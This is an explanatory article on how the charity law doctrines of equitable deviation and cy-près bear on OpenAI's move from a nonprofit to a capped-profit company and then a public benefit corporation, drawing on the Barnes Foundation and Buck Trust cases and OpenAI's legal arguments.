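# Equitable deviation and cy-près in the restructuring of OpenAI

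## OpenAI's legal structure from 2015 to 2026 and who supervises a charity

Equitable deviation and cy-près are charity law doctrines that govern how far a charity may depart from its founding terms. Under equitable deviation, a court lets a charity change its means (its methods, structure, or the administrative terms set by its founders) when unforeseen circumstances obstruct its purpose. Under cy-près, a court redirects the charity's assets to a new purpose close to the old one, but only after the old purpose has failed by a legal test, which is much harder to show. Since 2024, lawyers and charities have argued over what these doctrines mean for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab with no products, and ten years later the nonprofit controlled a business worth about $500 billion.

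### Charities and who can sue them

A charity's purpose is the public end to which the law ties its assets. The founding document or the terms of a gift state that purpose. Rose Chan Loui, who writes on nonprofit law, contrasts it with a personal goal or a promise between friends, and calls a nonprofit's purpose "a binding commitment made to the public". Means are whatever the charity uses to achieve its purpose. Suppose a donor leaves money to treat the sick poor of a town in a hospital on Mill Street. Treating the sick poor is the purpose, and the street address is almost certainly part of the means. A court might have to consider whether "in a hospital" is part of the purpose or the means.

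A charity can be a trust or a nonprofit corporation, among other forms. In a charitable trust, trustees hold donated property for a charitable purpose. A nonprofit corporation owns its property, and a board of directors runs the corporation under its certificate of incorporation. OpenAI, Inc. is a Delaware nonprofit corporation. Courts developed much of charity law for trusts, and lawyers disagree about how much of it applies to corporations.

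Unlike an ordinary company, a nonprofit corporation has no stockholders to own it, elect its directors and share in its profits. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the nonprofit filed with California's attorney general, includes its founding papers. The certificate of 8 December 2015 rules out capital stock and irrevocably dedicates the corporation's property to its purposes. If the corporation dissolves, whatever remains after its debts must go to another charity or to a government for public use. The bylaws make the sitting directors the only members, with the exclusive right to elect and remove directors. The certificate instead says there are no members, but in either case the board picks its own successors and no outsider has a vote.

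If the trustees of a family trust misuse the money, the family can sue, but a charity's beneficiaries are the public, or some part of it, and an ordinary member of the public has no personal claim to enforce. State attorneys general enforce charitable trusts instead. The ALI Adviser, a site of the American Law Institute, traces this role to early English common law, under which the king had a duty as *parens patriae*, "parent of the country", to protect subjects who could not protect themselves. His law officers defended charities on that basis, and the attorneys general of the American states took over the job. Few others can sue. The Restatement (Third) of Trusts is one of the Institute's influential summaries of American law. In a passage quoted by DCBA, a Pennsylvania bar association, it allows a suit to enforce a charitable trust by the attorney general or a similar public officer, a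 fellow or successor trustee, the person who created the trust, or somebody with a special interest in it.

The attorney general's authority extends beyond trusts. NAAG (2021), the national association of state attorneys general, describes a responsibility for all charitable assets, including those of nonprofit corporations and money that a charity raised from the public and holds as general funds. This is the attorneys general's own account of their powers, but in OpenAI's case the law of both Delaware and California supports it. Delaware has authority because OpenAI, Inc. is incorporated there. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), state law makes the attorney general the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity". California has authority because OpenAI operates and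 holds assets there. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI cites a state statute that covers out-of-state nonprofits on that ground.

Interventions of this kind are rare. A spokesperson for Delaware's attorney general told The Philadelphia Inquirer that they usually concern nonprofit hospitals (*How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*). An attorney general can have full authority to supervise a nonprofit corporation such as OpenAI, Inc. while lawyers still dispute which rules the attorney general should apply, including whether cy-près binds the corporation.

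### The nonprofit of 2015

At first, OpenAI, Inc. did the research itself, under its own board. Nobody had a claim on profits, because its certificate of incorporation barred any private person from benefiting from its income, and it had no income from sales anyway. Donors paid for the work. In an account of its own history, OpenAI (2024) counted $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Elon Musk, along with free or discounted computing from Amazon, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud.

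OpenAI now says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The 2015 certificate worded the mission differently, and the later dispute is partly about how much that difference matters.

### The capped-profit company of 2019

The founders had expected donations to be enough, but they came to believe that progress depended on computing power and that they would need to raise something like $10 billion to build AGI. On 11 March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit partnership called OpenAI LP, which took over the research and most of the staff.

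Outside investors could earn a return only up to a multiple of their investment agreed in advance. For the first round the multiple was 100, so someone who invested $10 million could get back at most $1 billion, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. Employees' returns were also capped, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later investors. OpenAI predicted in its announcement that success would generate "orders of magnitude" more value than the company would owe to its investors and staff. If so, the nonprofit's claim to the remainder would be the largest share, though it would be worth nothing unless the company became enormously profitable.

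The nonprofit's board kept control. Only a minority of its directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, a published statement of principles, came first, even if they lost everything they had put in. Chan Loui notes that the investor papers suggested viewing contributions "in the spirit of a donation".

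The nonprofit also moved assets into the new company. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, states that the nonprofit received fair value in return through a capped stake, priced by an independent valuation, on top of its claim to everything above the caps. The letter, which argues OpenAI's case, gives no figure.

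Despite the unusual terms, the company raised over $100 million from investors at first, and then $1 billion from Microsoft. By early 2025 it had raised more than $20 billion, according to an estimate that Chan Loui cites. It released its first commercial product in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its legal power to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive, but nearly all of the staff backed him and he returned.

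### The plan of December 2024

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI proposed a different arrangement. It wrote that it needed more money than it had imagined, and that investors wanted conventional shares at that scale. The for-profit would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company that names a public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its interest for PBC shares, at a value that independent advisers would set. It would then hire its own staff and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

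Under this plan, control would have passed to the PBC's own board, and profits would have gone to stockholders in proportion to their shares, with the nonprofit as one stockholder among several. Chan Loui described the result as the old structure "turned on its head", with the parent reduced to a typical corporate foundation. OpenAI answered that a richer nonprofit and a better-funded company would both serve the same mission.

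After news reports that a restructuring was coming, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024, before OpenAI had published its plan. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets.

### The reversal of 5 May 2025

OpenAI never carried out the December plan. On 5 May 2025, after hearing from civic leaders and talking with both attorneys general, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Fortune (2025) reported this as a change of course, but only the plan for control had changed. The for-profit would still become a PBC, and ordinary stock would still replace the capped returns, so the nonprofit would lose its claim to everything above the caps. Altman told employees that caps had made sense when it looked as if one AGI project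 might dominate the field, but no longer did with many strong competitors.

### What the directors of a PBC must balance

Both the December plan and its replacement relied on the PBC, so its rules matter. Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC to be run in a way that balances three things:

- the stockholders' financial interests;
- the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects;
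- the public benefit that the company names in its certificate.

The statute defines a public benefit broadly, as a positive effect (or a smaller negative one) on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. It sets no ranking or weights. The 2019 agreements put the mission ahead of investors' returns, but if a PBC's certificate adds nothing further, its directors weigh the mission alongside those returns.

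The standard for judging the balance is loose. A director meets it if the decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Directors owe no duty under these provisions to members of the public who stand to gain from the benefit, and only stockholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balance. At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation, a 2% holding is worth about $10 billion. For a company listed on a national stock exchange, a stake worth $2 million is enough. A PBC must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted the benefit, but the statute does not require it to publish the report.

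These rules give directors considerable freedom to put a mission ahead of profit but do very little to require it. Pressure on a PBC to keep to its mission has to come from its certificate, its contracts or whoever chooses its directors.

### The recapitalization of October 2025

In September 2025, OpenAI's board chair put the nonprofit's planned stake at more than $100 billion (Taylor, 2025, *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*). The transaction closed on 28 October. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit became OpenAI Group PBC, with the same mission (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*).

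According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation holds 26% of the equity, then worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft holds roughly 27%. Current and former employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. All the ordinary shares now rise and fall in value together, with no cap on returns.

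The Foundation's control comes from a separate security, the Class N stock, which carries the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors and a right to remove them. Bracy and Aguilar (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could therefore sell its entire 26% and still choose the board. But according to the memorandum with California, the Foundation's control lasts only as long as it holds the Class N stock, which its board may decide to give up. The two attorneys general also attached conditions, including that the PBC's directors consider only the mission on questions of safety and security.

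| Structure | Who controlled the business | Who had a claim on the profits |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit, 2015 | The nonprofit's board, directly | No private person |
| Capped-profit company, 2019 | The nonprofit's board | Investors and employees up to their caps (100 times for the first round), then the nonprofit |
| Plan of December 2024, never carried out | The PBC's own board | Stockholders in proportion to their shares, including the nonprofit |
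| Recapitalization, October 2025 | The PBC's board, which the nonprofit appoints and can remove | Stockholders in proportion to their shares: the nonprofit 26%, Microsoft about 27%, employees and other investors 47% |

How much control the Foundation kept is debatable. OpenAI writes that the Foundation "continues to control" the company, and most parent companies do control a subsidiary by choosing its board. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a campaign that had opposed the December plan, called the outcome a substantial improvement on that plan but "a significant downgrade" from 2019, when the nonprofit's control extended to the management of the business. It also noted that the PBC's certificate limits the Foundation's control by allowing a two-thirds vote of shareholders to remove directors too. Other shareholders cannot, however, remove more than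 a third of the board in any twelve months.

Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report on the Foundation's tax filing, which valued its equity at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion. The Foundation had started that year with about $14 million on hand. The difference overstates its gain, because the $14 million can hardly include its old claim to profits above the caps, which it gave up in the exchange. The company is now preparing to sell shares to the public, and Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*, reported its confidential IPO filing on 8 June 2026.

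OpenAI maintains that its mission has not changed. If benefiting humanity is its whole purpose, then the partnership, the caps and the shares look like means, which a charity has a fair amount of freedom to change. Chan Loui reads the purpose more narrowly, as tied to the nonprofit's own control over how OpenAI develops AGI. On her reading, the December plan would have abandoned that purpose, and the deal that replaced it needs a closer look. The question for each step, in 2019, December 2024 and October 2025, is whether it changed OpenAI's means or its purpose.

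## What a court requires to change a charity's means or its purpose

The standard wording of the tests for equitable deviation and cy-près comes from the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, its predecessor the Restatement (Second), and the Uniform Trust Code. Judges often follow the Restatements, though no legislature enacted either. The Uniform Trust Code is a model statute that a state can adopt, amend or ignore.

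| Text | What a court must find for deviation | What a court must find for cy-près |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement (Second), 1959 | § 381: obeying a term is impossible or illegal, or unforeseen circumstances mean that obeying it would defeat or substantially impair the trust's purposes | § 399: the particular purpose is or has become impossible, impracticable or illegal, and the donor had a more general charitable intention |
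| Uniform Trust Code, 2000 | § 412: unforeseen circumstances mean that a change will further the trust's purposes; or, for an administrative term, keeping it would be impracticable or wasteful or would impair the trust's administration | § 413: the particular purpose has become unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve or wasteful |
| Restatement (Third), 2003 | § 66: unforeseen circumstances hinder the trust's purposes | § 67: the purpose is or has become unlawful, impossible or impracticable, or it is or has become wasteful to spend all of the property on it |

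### Equitable deviation

Section 381 releases trustees from a term if obeying it is impossible or illegal, or if obeying it would badly damage the trust's purposes because of circumstances the donor neither knew about nor anticipated. Lopez (2009) quotes the section in full in *A Revaluation of Cy Pres Redux*. Sare (2013) notes in *Changing Donor-Imposed Restrictions* that lawyers use the doctrine most often against limits on selling or investing donated property.

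The newer texts require less. Brody (2004), in *The Legal Framework for Restricted Gifts*, reads § 66 as requiring only that unforeseen circumstances hinder the gift's purposes, not that they substantially impair them. Under § 412(a) of the Code, a court may respond to unforeseen circumstances if a change would further those purposes, but it must follow the donor's probable intention as far as practicable. Section 412(b) does not require unforeseen circumstances for changes to administrative terms. According to the Code's official comment, reprinted by the Kansas Judicial Council, this power has no direct precedent in the common law.

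According to the same comment, "unforeseen" circumstances may also include those that already existed when the donor set up the trust, provided the donor did not anticipate them. The comment describes the aim as changing "inopportune details" so that the trust better serves the donor's broader purposes. Because those purposes stay the same, a court has no reason to ask whether the donor would have accepted different ones.

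### Cy-près

Cy-près is short for the Norman French phrase *cy pres comme possible*, meaning "as near as possible". Sare recounts that English courts often applied the doctrine after Henry VIII dissolved the monasteries, because hundreds of trusts paid for Catholic masses that had become illegal.

All three texts in the table list impracticability as a ground separate from impossibility. Many people nevertheless believe that strict impossibility is required, and judges have encouraged the belief. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Latimer Trust* (2013), the judge first described cy-près at common law (the law that judges have made case by case) as covering a purpose that has become "impossible or impractical". A few lines later, drawing on an article from 1887, he wrote that a court may step in only when the purpose becomes "absolutely impossible".

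Impossibility and illegality are usually easy to recognize. Sare's examples are a fund for a university's home economics department after the university has stopped teaching the subject, and an endowed post that excludes Black candidates. Impracticability takes more judgment. Suppose a donor leaves a modest sum to set up a scholarship foundation, but running it would use up the money meant for students. The trustees could still set it up, but doing so would defeat the donor's intention, so a court can send the money to a charity that already awards scholarships.

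A fund can also be far too big for its purpose. Some courts dealt with such surpluses by stretching the word "impracticable", as Brody notes, but the Code and the Restatement (Third) added "wasteful" as a separate ground. In a comment that Brody quotes, the drafters warn that a standard of "merely 'better use'" will not suffice. The Code's reporter, David English, explained that waste normally means a fund far larger than the charitable scheme needs. Under § 67 the court redirects only the part that would go to waste. In 2013 Sare was still waiting for significant case law on the new ground. He thought judges might treat any inefficient use of money as waste, or might limit waste to surpluses that arise when a gift's value rises dramatically.

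Traditionally, a court could change a charity's purpose only if that purpose had failed and the donor had a more general charitable intention. If the donor had cared only about the one project, the trust ended and the property went back to the donor or the donor's heirs, which gave heirs a reason to sue. To decide whether the donor had a general intention, courts have looked at the wording of the gift, how long it was to last, what kind of charity received it and whether the donor had provided for its return. Magallanes lists this evidence in *Beyond Donor Intent* and finds that courts now rarely let a charitable trust fail for lack of a general intention. The Code goes further and presumes a general intention, because its drafters thought that most donors would prefer the money to go to another charity. Lopez objects that this favors the public interest too much, and would presume instead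 that the donor meant only the named purpose.

Neither § 399 nor § 413 separately requires that the circumstances be unforeseen. What the donor foresaw still matters, because cy-près fills a gap that the donor left. A donor who foresaw the failure and named a second charity has usually left no gap. Where the donor was silent, the court tries to work out what he or she would have wanted.

The texts differ on how close the substitute must be to the original purpose. The old standard was "as near as possible". Section 399 requires a purpose within the donor's general intention, § 67 one that "reasonably approximates" the original, and § 413 one "consistent with" the donor's charitable purposes. State versions also vary, and the West Virginia Code's *Cy pres* section keeps "as nearly as possible".

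Judges can interpret a donor's purpose narrowly. In a case Magallanes describes, Panthea Hopkins left her house to a church in 1899 as a home for its pastor. The church later wanted to sell the house, put the proceeds in its general account and pay the pastor a housing allowance. The court allowed the sale but ordered the church to keep the proceeds in a separate trust for housing the pastor, because it found no sign that Hopkins had meant to support the church more broadly.

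### The rules in Delaware and California

Lopez's 2009 list of twenty-one jurisdictions that had adopted the Code included neither Delaware nor California. Their own rules therefore matter, although lawyers dispute how far any of those rules apply to a nonprofit corporation such as OpenAI, Inc.

Delaware's statute on cy-près is much stricter than the national texts. The original 1979 version, in the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Chapter 35, Part IV, Title 12*, covered a charitable purpose that had become "indefinite or impossible or impractical of fulfillment". Today's § 3541, in the Delaware Code's *Chapter 35. Trusts*, applies only if the purpose has become unlawful under the state or federal constitution or the trust would no longer serve any purpose. Impracticability is no longer a ground, and the legislature never added waste as one. The statute is more generous in one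 respect. Once a ground exists, the court must redirect the property "whether or not such purposes be specific or general", so nobody has to prove a general charitable intention.

The 2013 Delaware Court of Chancery case illustrates how little room this leaves. In 1924 Mary Latimer put $5,000 in trust to maintain two burial lots in a Wilmington cemetery. By 2013 the fund held about $500,000, and the lots had needed only one payment in the previous ten years, of $13,070.50. The cemetery, which had more than 22,000 graves and an annual deficit, asked for 3% of the fund each year, or about $15,000. Vice Chancellor Laster compared this to asking the court to act as "an equitable Robin Hood" and refused.

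He held that a trust for private graves was not charitable, which ruled out cy-près at common law, and that § 3541 did not cover burial lots either. He added that even if § 3541 had applied, the surplus would not have justified cy-près, because the legislature had chosen to leave waste out of the statute. He also refused deviation, under a test that closely follows § 381, because the trustee could still carry out the terms and Latimer had planned for threats to the graves.

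The remarks on waste carry less weight than a ruling about a charity would, because the trust was not charitable, but they rest on wording that is still in the statute. Laster also noted that nobody knew how far the statute had displaced the older common-law doctrine, under which an impracticable purpose might be enough. The legislature has since added an opening sentence to § 3541 that forbids any change to a trust's charitable purpose except under that section or § 3342, "notwithstanding any other provision of this Code or other law". This appears to rule out changes under the common-law doctrine.

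California's courts have used a more conventional test. In *Estate of Puckett*, decided by the California Court of Appeal in 1980, one side disputed the elements of § 399, arguing that the purpose had not become impossible, impracticable or illegal and that the donor had no general charitable intention. The court, quoting its earlier decisions, described the remedy as a "related charitable purpose" that carries out the donor's intention "as nearly as possible".

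### Three levels of change

Suppose a donor leaves $10 million in trust to run a free clinic at 40 Mill Street for a town's uninsured residents. If the investments earn 4%, the trustees have $400,000 a year to spend.

**What trustees may do alone.** The clinic's trustees can hire nurses, extend the opening hours and change suppliers without a court's approval, because the donor left those decisions to them. They can also interpret the terms of the gift sensibly. Sare imagines a bequest for "a soup kitchen" in a particular city that grows large enough to pay for several. The charity might reasonably read the gift as allowing several kitchens there, but probably not a kitchen in another city or a homeless shelter. Similarly, the clinic's trustees could probably add a dentist but could not open a shelter.

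Donors can give trustees wider powers in advance. *The Buck Trust* (Dale, 1987) explains that community foundations, which manage many donors' gifts for one area, commonly have a "variance power" to change a gift's purpose without going to court. Some states also make it easier to change small gifts. In New York, according to Sare, a nonprofit corporation can alter a restriction on a fund that is worth less than $100,000 and more than 20 years old if the attorney general does not object within 90 days, but it still needs one of the usual cy-près grounds. A $10 million clinic would exceed the $100,000 limit.

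The river starts to flood Mill Street. Repairs take $300,000 of the yearly $400,000, and the clinic closes for months at a time. Because the trust names the address, the trustees need a court's permission to move. They ask for deviation, arguing that the donor did not anticipate the floods and that staying would substantially impair the treatment of uninsured people. If the court agrees, the clinic reopens on higher ground in the same town. The trustees do not have to prove that treating the uninsured has become impracticable, because they intend to keep doing it.

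Suppose instead that the state starts to provide free medical care for everyone, and the clinic runs out of patients. A new building would not help. The trustees now need cy-près, so they have to show that the clinic's purpose has failed and that their proposed use is close enough to it. In a state that follows the traditional rule, they also need evidence that the donor wanted to help people in some way beyond this clinic. A plan to pay for the same residents' transport to hospital would have a fair chance of approval, while a plan for an art museum would have almost no chance.

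If the clinic is still busy, the trustees cannot use cy-près just because they have learned that mosquito nets would save more lives for the money. A surplus is a harder case. If the fund grew to $300 million and the clinic could use only a small part of the income, a court applying the Code could keep the clinic fully funded and redirect the excess. A Delaware court would probably refuse, because the trust would still serve a charitable purpose.

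### The Barnes Foundation: a move allowed as deviation

Albert Barnes arranged his art collection in a gallery in Lower Merion, a suburb of Philadelphia. The collection included about 180 Renoirs, 69 Cézannes and 59 Matisses. In 2002 the foundation that ran the gallery asked the local Orphans' Court, which oversees charities there, for permission to move the collection to central Philadelphia and enlarge its board from five seats to 15. Barnes's terms prohibited both changes. According to Quimbee's case summary, *The Barnes Foundation, a Corporation*, the foundation argued that it could not keep operating without support from other philanthropic institutions, which would help only if the collection moved.

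In his first ruling, in January 2004, Judge Stanley Ott held that he might permit the move if it proved to be the least drastic deviation from Barnes's wishes. Super Lawyers' *Keeping Matisse in the Hood* reports that he required the board to find out how much it could raise by selling undisplayed art and a property called Ker-Feal, and to study whether the move made economic sense. Museums regard selling art to pay bills as unethical, but Ott wrote that those objections "may have to yield to the donor's expressed wishes".

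He approved the move that December. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge backs move by Barnes Gallery* (2004), he accepted that the foundation needed a more accessible site to avoid going broke, and three Philadelphia foundations had promised to help raise $150 million if it moved. Of that, $100 million was for a building and $50 million was to help sustain the collection, according to *Barnes Collection to Join Philly's Museum Mile* (2004). The new gallery had to reproduce Barnes's arrangement of the art.

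Ott analyzed the move as deviation because he took the foundation's purpose to be the one in its charter, "to promote the advancement of education and the appreciation of the fine arts". If education is the purpose, a building in Lower Merion is one means of pursuing it. A letter defending him in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Real Meaning of a Court Battle* says that he quoted the charter's words on the first page of his January opinion and did not think the case was about changing the mission.

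Opponents of the move thought the location mattered much more. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Donors Held Hostage* points out that the new site was closer to the Philadelphia Museum of Art, which Barnes detested. In 2011, with the new museum under construction, Ott found no reason to revisit his decision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Barnes Foundation’s disputed relocation is upheld by judge*.

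### The Buck Trust: cy-près refused

Beryl Buck died in 1975 in Marin County, just north of San Francisco. Her will left money to care for the needy "in Marin County, California" and for other charitable purposes "in that county". The bequest included 69,156 shares in an oil company. Dale reports that they were worth about $11.7 million for tax purposes, or $170 each. In 1979 Shell bought them for $3,665 each, which gave the trust $253 million. By early 1987 the trust had about $450 million to spend in a county of 227,000 people that was the second wealthiest in the country.

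The San Francisco Foundation, a community foundation for five counties, distributed the money and wanted to spend some of it outside Marin. Using its variance power required a unanimous vote that its committee could never reach, so the foundation petitioned a California court for cy-près.

Buck's general charitable intention was clear, because her will sent the assets to other charities if its purposes could not be accomplished. No party seriously argued that spending the money in Marin was impossible or illegal, so the main dispute was over the meaning of "impracticable".

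The foundation's own papers did not help its case. According to a 1979 memorandum written at its law firm, no American court had yet applied cy-près as liberally as the foundation would need. In January 1983 its director wrote that worthwhile requests from Marin substantially exceeded the trust's income, and that he expected this to last at least five more years. A consultant the foundation hired concluded that no level of giving was likely to eliminate a community's legitimate needs.

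California's attorney general opposed the petition, and the Marin County Superior Court refused it in August 1986. According to Brody, the court reasoned that the trustees could spend all of the income "effectively and efficiently" in Marin and that the geographic restriction was "unequivocal". The foundation resigned, and another trustee replaced it. Dale argues that the foundation had known existing law was against it and had hoped to change it on appeal. But nobody appealed, so no higher court considered whether "impracticable" could have so broad a meaning.

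John Simon, a law professor at Yale, thought the court should have applied cy-près on a theory of "posthumous surprise". He argued that Buck would have written a different restriction if she had known that she was giving away $400 million and not $10 million. Simon had some connection to the matter, since he had attended a meeting about the restriction that the foundation held in 1983. He may well be right about Buck, but a donor's surprise is closer to the test for deviation, where unforeseen circumstances can justify a change. Cy-près also requires that the purpose has failed, and the court had found that it had not.

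The later addition of "wasteful" might not have changed the result, because if the trustees could spend all of the money effectively in Marin, they had no surplus to redirect. Brody also observes that courts relax racial restrictions most readily and geographic ones least readily.

### Why the line between means and purpose is unstable

Both cases concerned a place that the donor had named. Ott treated Lower Merion as where the charity did its work, while the court in the Buck case treated Marin as part of the charity's purpose. That distinction is reasonable, since the Barnes foundation still taught people about art after its paintings moved five miles, whereas spending Buck's money in Oakland would have helped a different community. But it depends on how broadly a judge describes the purpose. The move did change Barnes's purpose if that was to show his paintings in the setting he had made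 for them, and the county boundary looks like an administrative detail if Buck's purpose was to help the needy near her home.

The wording of a gift may not show whether a term is a means or part of the purpose, because a donor can write a term as a method and still care about it more than anything else. Suppose the clinic's donor chose 40 Mill Street because her son had died there waiting for a doctor. She might have preferred a worse clinic at that address to a better one across town. A court that knew her reasons might decide that the address was part of the purpose, even though the trust's wording would be the same.

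This problem had already come up in 1992, when a court used deviation to lift the Barnes Foundation's ban, imposed by its founder, on lending its paintings. The court called the ban administrative, but Sare reports that critics asked whether it was integral to a school whose teaching depended on always having the art at hand. Sare adds that a charity almost always benefits if a court classes a restriction as administrative, because the grounds for deviation are easier to meet. Charities therefore have a reason to describe their purposes broadly and to describe everything else as means.

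Courts have also used the labels inconsistently. Lopez quotes a committee of lawyers who complained in 1973 that judges often invoked cy-près to change mere details. Other judges had used deviation to change purposes, because their states did not recognize cy-près by name. The Code has blurred the line further by allowing deviation from terms about who receives the money as well as administrative terms, and its official comment allows cy-près for administrative terms. A commentary on JD Supra discusses a trust that may invest only in insured bank accounts and government securities, and concludes that it is hard to say what practical difference the choice of doctrine would make.

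Brody treats limits on investments as administrative because a charity usually holds investments only for the money they bring in. Brody makes an exception for an investment that advances the charitable purpose apart from the income it produces. A charity that controls a company might hold its shares for income, to advance its purpose, or for both reasons.

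## The case that OpenAI changed only its means

OpenAI says that its mission has stayed the same since 2015 and that it has changed only how it pursues it. Two of its lawyers argued this in a 13-page letter to California's attorney general on 15 May 2025, ten days after OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The letter, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), was a reply to the April petition.

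### The argument in the letter

The lawyers write that OpenAI's founders adopted the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and set up a nonprofit because they believed a public charity would be "the most effective vehicle to further that mission". On this account, even the nonprofit form was a means of pursuing the mission.

The capped-profit company created in 2019 adopted the nonprofit's mission and stayed under its board's control. OpenAI told investors that the company might never make a profit and could put all of its cash back into research. The lawyers also quote a brief that a group of former employees submitted in support of Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor who had sued OpenAI for breach of charitable trust. The former employees called the arrangement, a charity in control of for-profit subsidiaries, "a crucial part" of OpenAI's strategy and a "fundamental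 safeguard" for its mission. That praise makes it hard for them to argue that creating the 2019 structure betrayed the charity, but it doesn't support a plan to give up the nonprofit's control, which is what they valued.

The petitioners had also accused OpenAI of failing to protect its charitable assets. In reply, the lawyers point to the independent valuation of 2019 and argue that the charity's property changed form but was not diverted. They contrast this change with two California cases the petitioners had cited. In *Lynch v. Spilman* (1967), a nonprofit corporation had allegedly handed charitable property to its own members for nothing. In the *Los Angeles County Pioneer Society* case (1953), a charity's members allegedly received its assets when it dissolved. OpenAI's employees received financial interests in the company, but the lawyers regard these as pay that OpenAI had to offer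 to recruit the staff it needed.

The lawyers insist that the 2025 plan would not convert a charity into a business. OpenAI, Inc. would remain a nonprofit corporation, and only its subsidiary would become a PBC. The nonprofit would still choose the PBC's directors, and the PBC would need the nonprofit's consent for a sale or a change of mission. The petitioners had compared the plan to the conversion of nonprofit health providers into for-profit companies in the 1990s. The lawyers answer that OpenAI's nonprofit was not converting, and that the California statute behind those cases covers health facilities.

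Finally, the lawyers argue that charities often own businesses. Their example is the Mozilla Foundation, which promotes an open and accessible internet partly through a for-profit subsidiary, the Mozilla Corporation. The subsidiary develops the Firefox browser, earns revenue and has made deals with Google and Yahoo.

When Musk's case went to trial in 2026, OpenAI added to this argument with testimony from Daniel Hemel, a tax lawyer. He had found that 92 of the 100 largest American charities had for-profit subsidiaries, Local News Matters reported. A subsidiary can also be much larger than its parent. Hemel cited the trust that runs a school for underprivileged children in Pennsylvania and owns Hershey, a candy company worth $30 billion. He said most of the nonprofits he examined had less control over their subsidiaries than OpenAI's nonprofit has over its own.

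This evidence makes it hard to argue that a charity changes its purpose just by owning a large company. But Hershey's candy business pays for a school, which is the charitable work, whereas OpenAI moved its charitable work into the subsidiary. Mozilla is a closer match because developing a browser is part of the foundation's mission. But the Mozilla Foundation owns all of the Mozilla Corporation, so the corporation's directors have no outside shareholders to satisfy.

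### The same argument under equitable deviation

The letter mentions neither equitable deviation nor cy-près, probably on purpose. By relying on deviation, OpenAI would concede that trust rules bind it and that it needed a court's permission. The lawyers accept only for the sake of argument that OpenAI's assets are in a charitable trust. They treat the restructuring more like the Mill Street clinic's decision to hire a nurse, which its trustees can make without a court.

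Suppose a court disagreed and held that the original structure was a binding term. OpenAI could then fall back on deviation, and its argument about 2019 would go roughly like this:

1. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.
2. Doing the research inside the nonprofit, with donated money, is an administrative term.
3. The founders did not anticipate how much computing power the research would need.
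4. If OpenAI had kept to donations, companies with no charitable mission would have overtaken it, which would have substantially impaired its purpose.
5. A for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control could raise the money without changing the purpose.

In the argument about the 2025 restructuring, the caps on returns would be the administrative term, and the unforeseen circumstance would be that investors who could provide enough capital wanted ordinary shares.

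If all five premises hold, the argument satisfies even the older test in § 381 of the Restatement (Second). OpenAI's trial lawyers came close to making this argument in The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026), where Sarah Eddy said that the mission "would not be feasible" without for-profit partnerships and structures. *An Open Letter* (2025), from the critics' group Not For Private Gain, accepts the wording of the purpose but rejects an assumption behind the fourth premise, that OpenAI's mission is to build AGI. If the letter is right, a shortage of money for building AGI does not necessarily obstruct the purpose.

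The Barnes Foundation is a helpful precedent for OpenAI because it also needed money that it could get only by changing its founder's terms. But OpenAI's 2019 restructuring is easier to defend under Judge Ott's standard of the least drastic deviation than its 2025 restructuring, which gave up the caps on investors' returns and, outside questions of safety and security, the rule that the mission comes first. OpenAI would have to explain why a smaller change in 2025 could not have raised the money. The Barnes Foundation also asked a court before it changed the terms, whereas OpenAI negotiated with two attorneys general.

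### What a fair price proves

The lawyers write that the nonprofit transferred "certain assets" in 2019, which understates the transfer. OpenAI's own representative testified that the nonprofit moved "substantially all" of its intellectual property, and every employee, to the for-profit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers drew on this testimony in January 2026 when she refused to dispose of Musk's claims before trial (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The same witness put the total profit cap "north of $250 billion", and the nonprofit would receive nothing from its claim to the remainder until the company had reached that cap.

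The valuation may still have been correct. In 2019 OpenAI had no commercial product, and nobody could be sure that its research would ever make money. But a fair price only shows that no private person took the charity's property. Suppose the Mill Street trustees sold their clinic for its full market value and spent the money on an art museum. The trust would have changed its purpose without becoming any poorer.

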